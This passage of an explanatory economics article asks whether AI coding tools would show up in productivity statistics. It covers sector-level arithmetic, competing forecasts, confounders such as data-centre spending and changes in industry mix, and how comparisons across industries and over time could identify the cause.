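The same change would be much easier to see within the information sector. If 1% of its workers went from average productivity to ten times that, the sector's output would rise by 9%, as in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 staff. That is more than the sector's recent six-point improvement. Figures for software companies alone would show the change more clearly still, because they would leave out telephone networks.

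Economists use the same kind of arithmetic to forecast AI's effect on whole economies, multiplying the share of work affected by the gain on that work. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares a forecast by Daron Acemoglu with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula but reached very different conclusions because they chose different inputs. The formula is therefore most useful for estimating how large an effect the data would show if the inputs were right, but it can't show whether they are.

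### Why a national rise would not settle the cause

Even if national productivity jumped by two points and the figure survived every revision, AI coding tools would be only one of many possible causes. Another is heavy spending on data centres, which Furman says is still the main way AI affects the American economy. That spending can raise measured productivity by keeping workers and machines busier, even before anyone has learned to use AI well.

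Average productivity can even rise when no one becomes more productive. Imagine an economy with two industries, each using 50 hours of labour. One produces $200 an hour and the other $50, so the average is $125. If the less productive industry cuts 10 hours and its output falls in proportion, the average rises to about $133. That is an increase of nearly 7%, even though total output has fallen and the remaining workers produce no more per hour than before.

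To measure real output, statisticians also have to separate inflation from price increases that reflect better products. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they will understate how much the software industry produces.

Even if AI clearly caused a productivity gain, the gain might have come from uses that don't depend on small software teams, such as answering customers in call centres or searching documents in law firms. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, explain that the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI of any kind. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but the results vary with the model used.

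Differences between industries and over time would be more informative than the national total. If coding tools caused a rise in productivity, output per hour should rise first and most in industries that employ many programmers, and more at firms that adopted agents early than at similar firms that waited. The rise should also come mainly after late 2025, when agents became reliable. A rise that was just as strong in restaurants and warehouses, or that began in 2020, would need another explanation.
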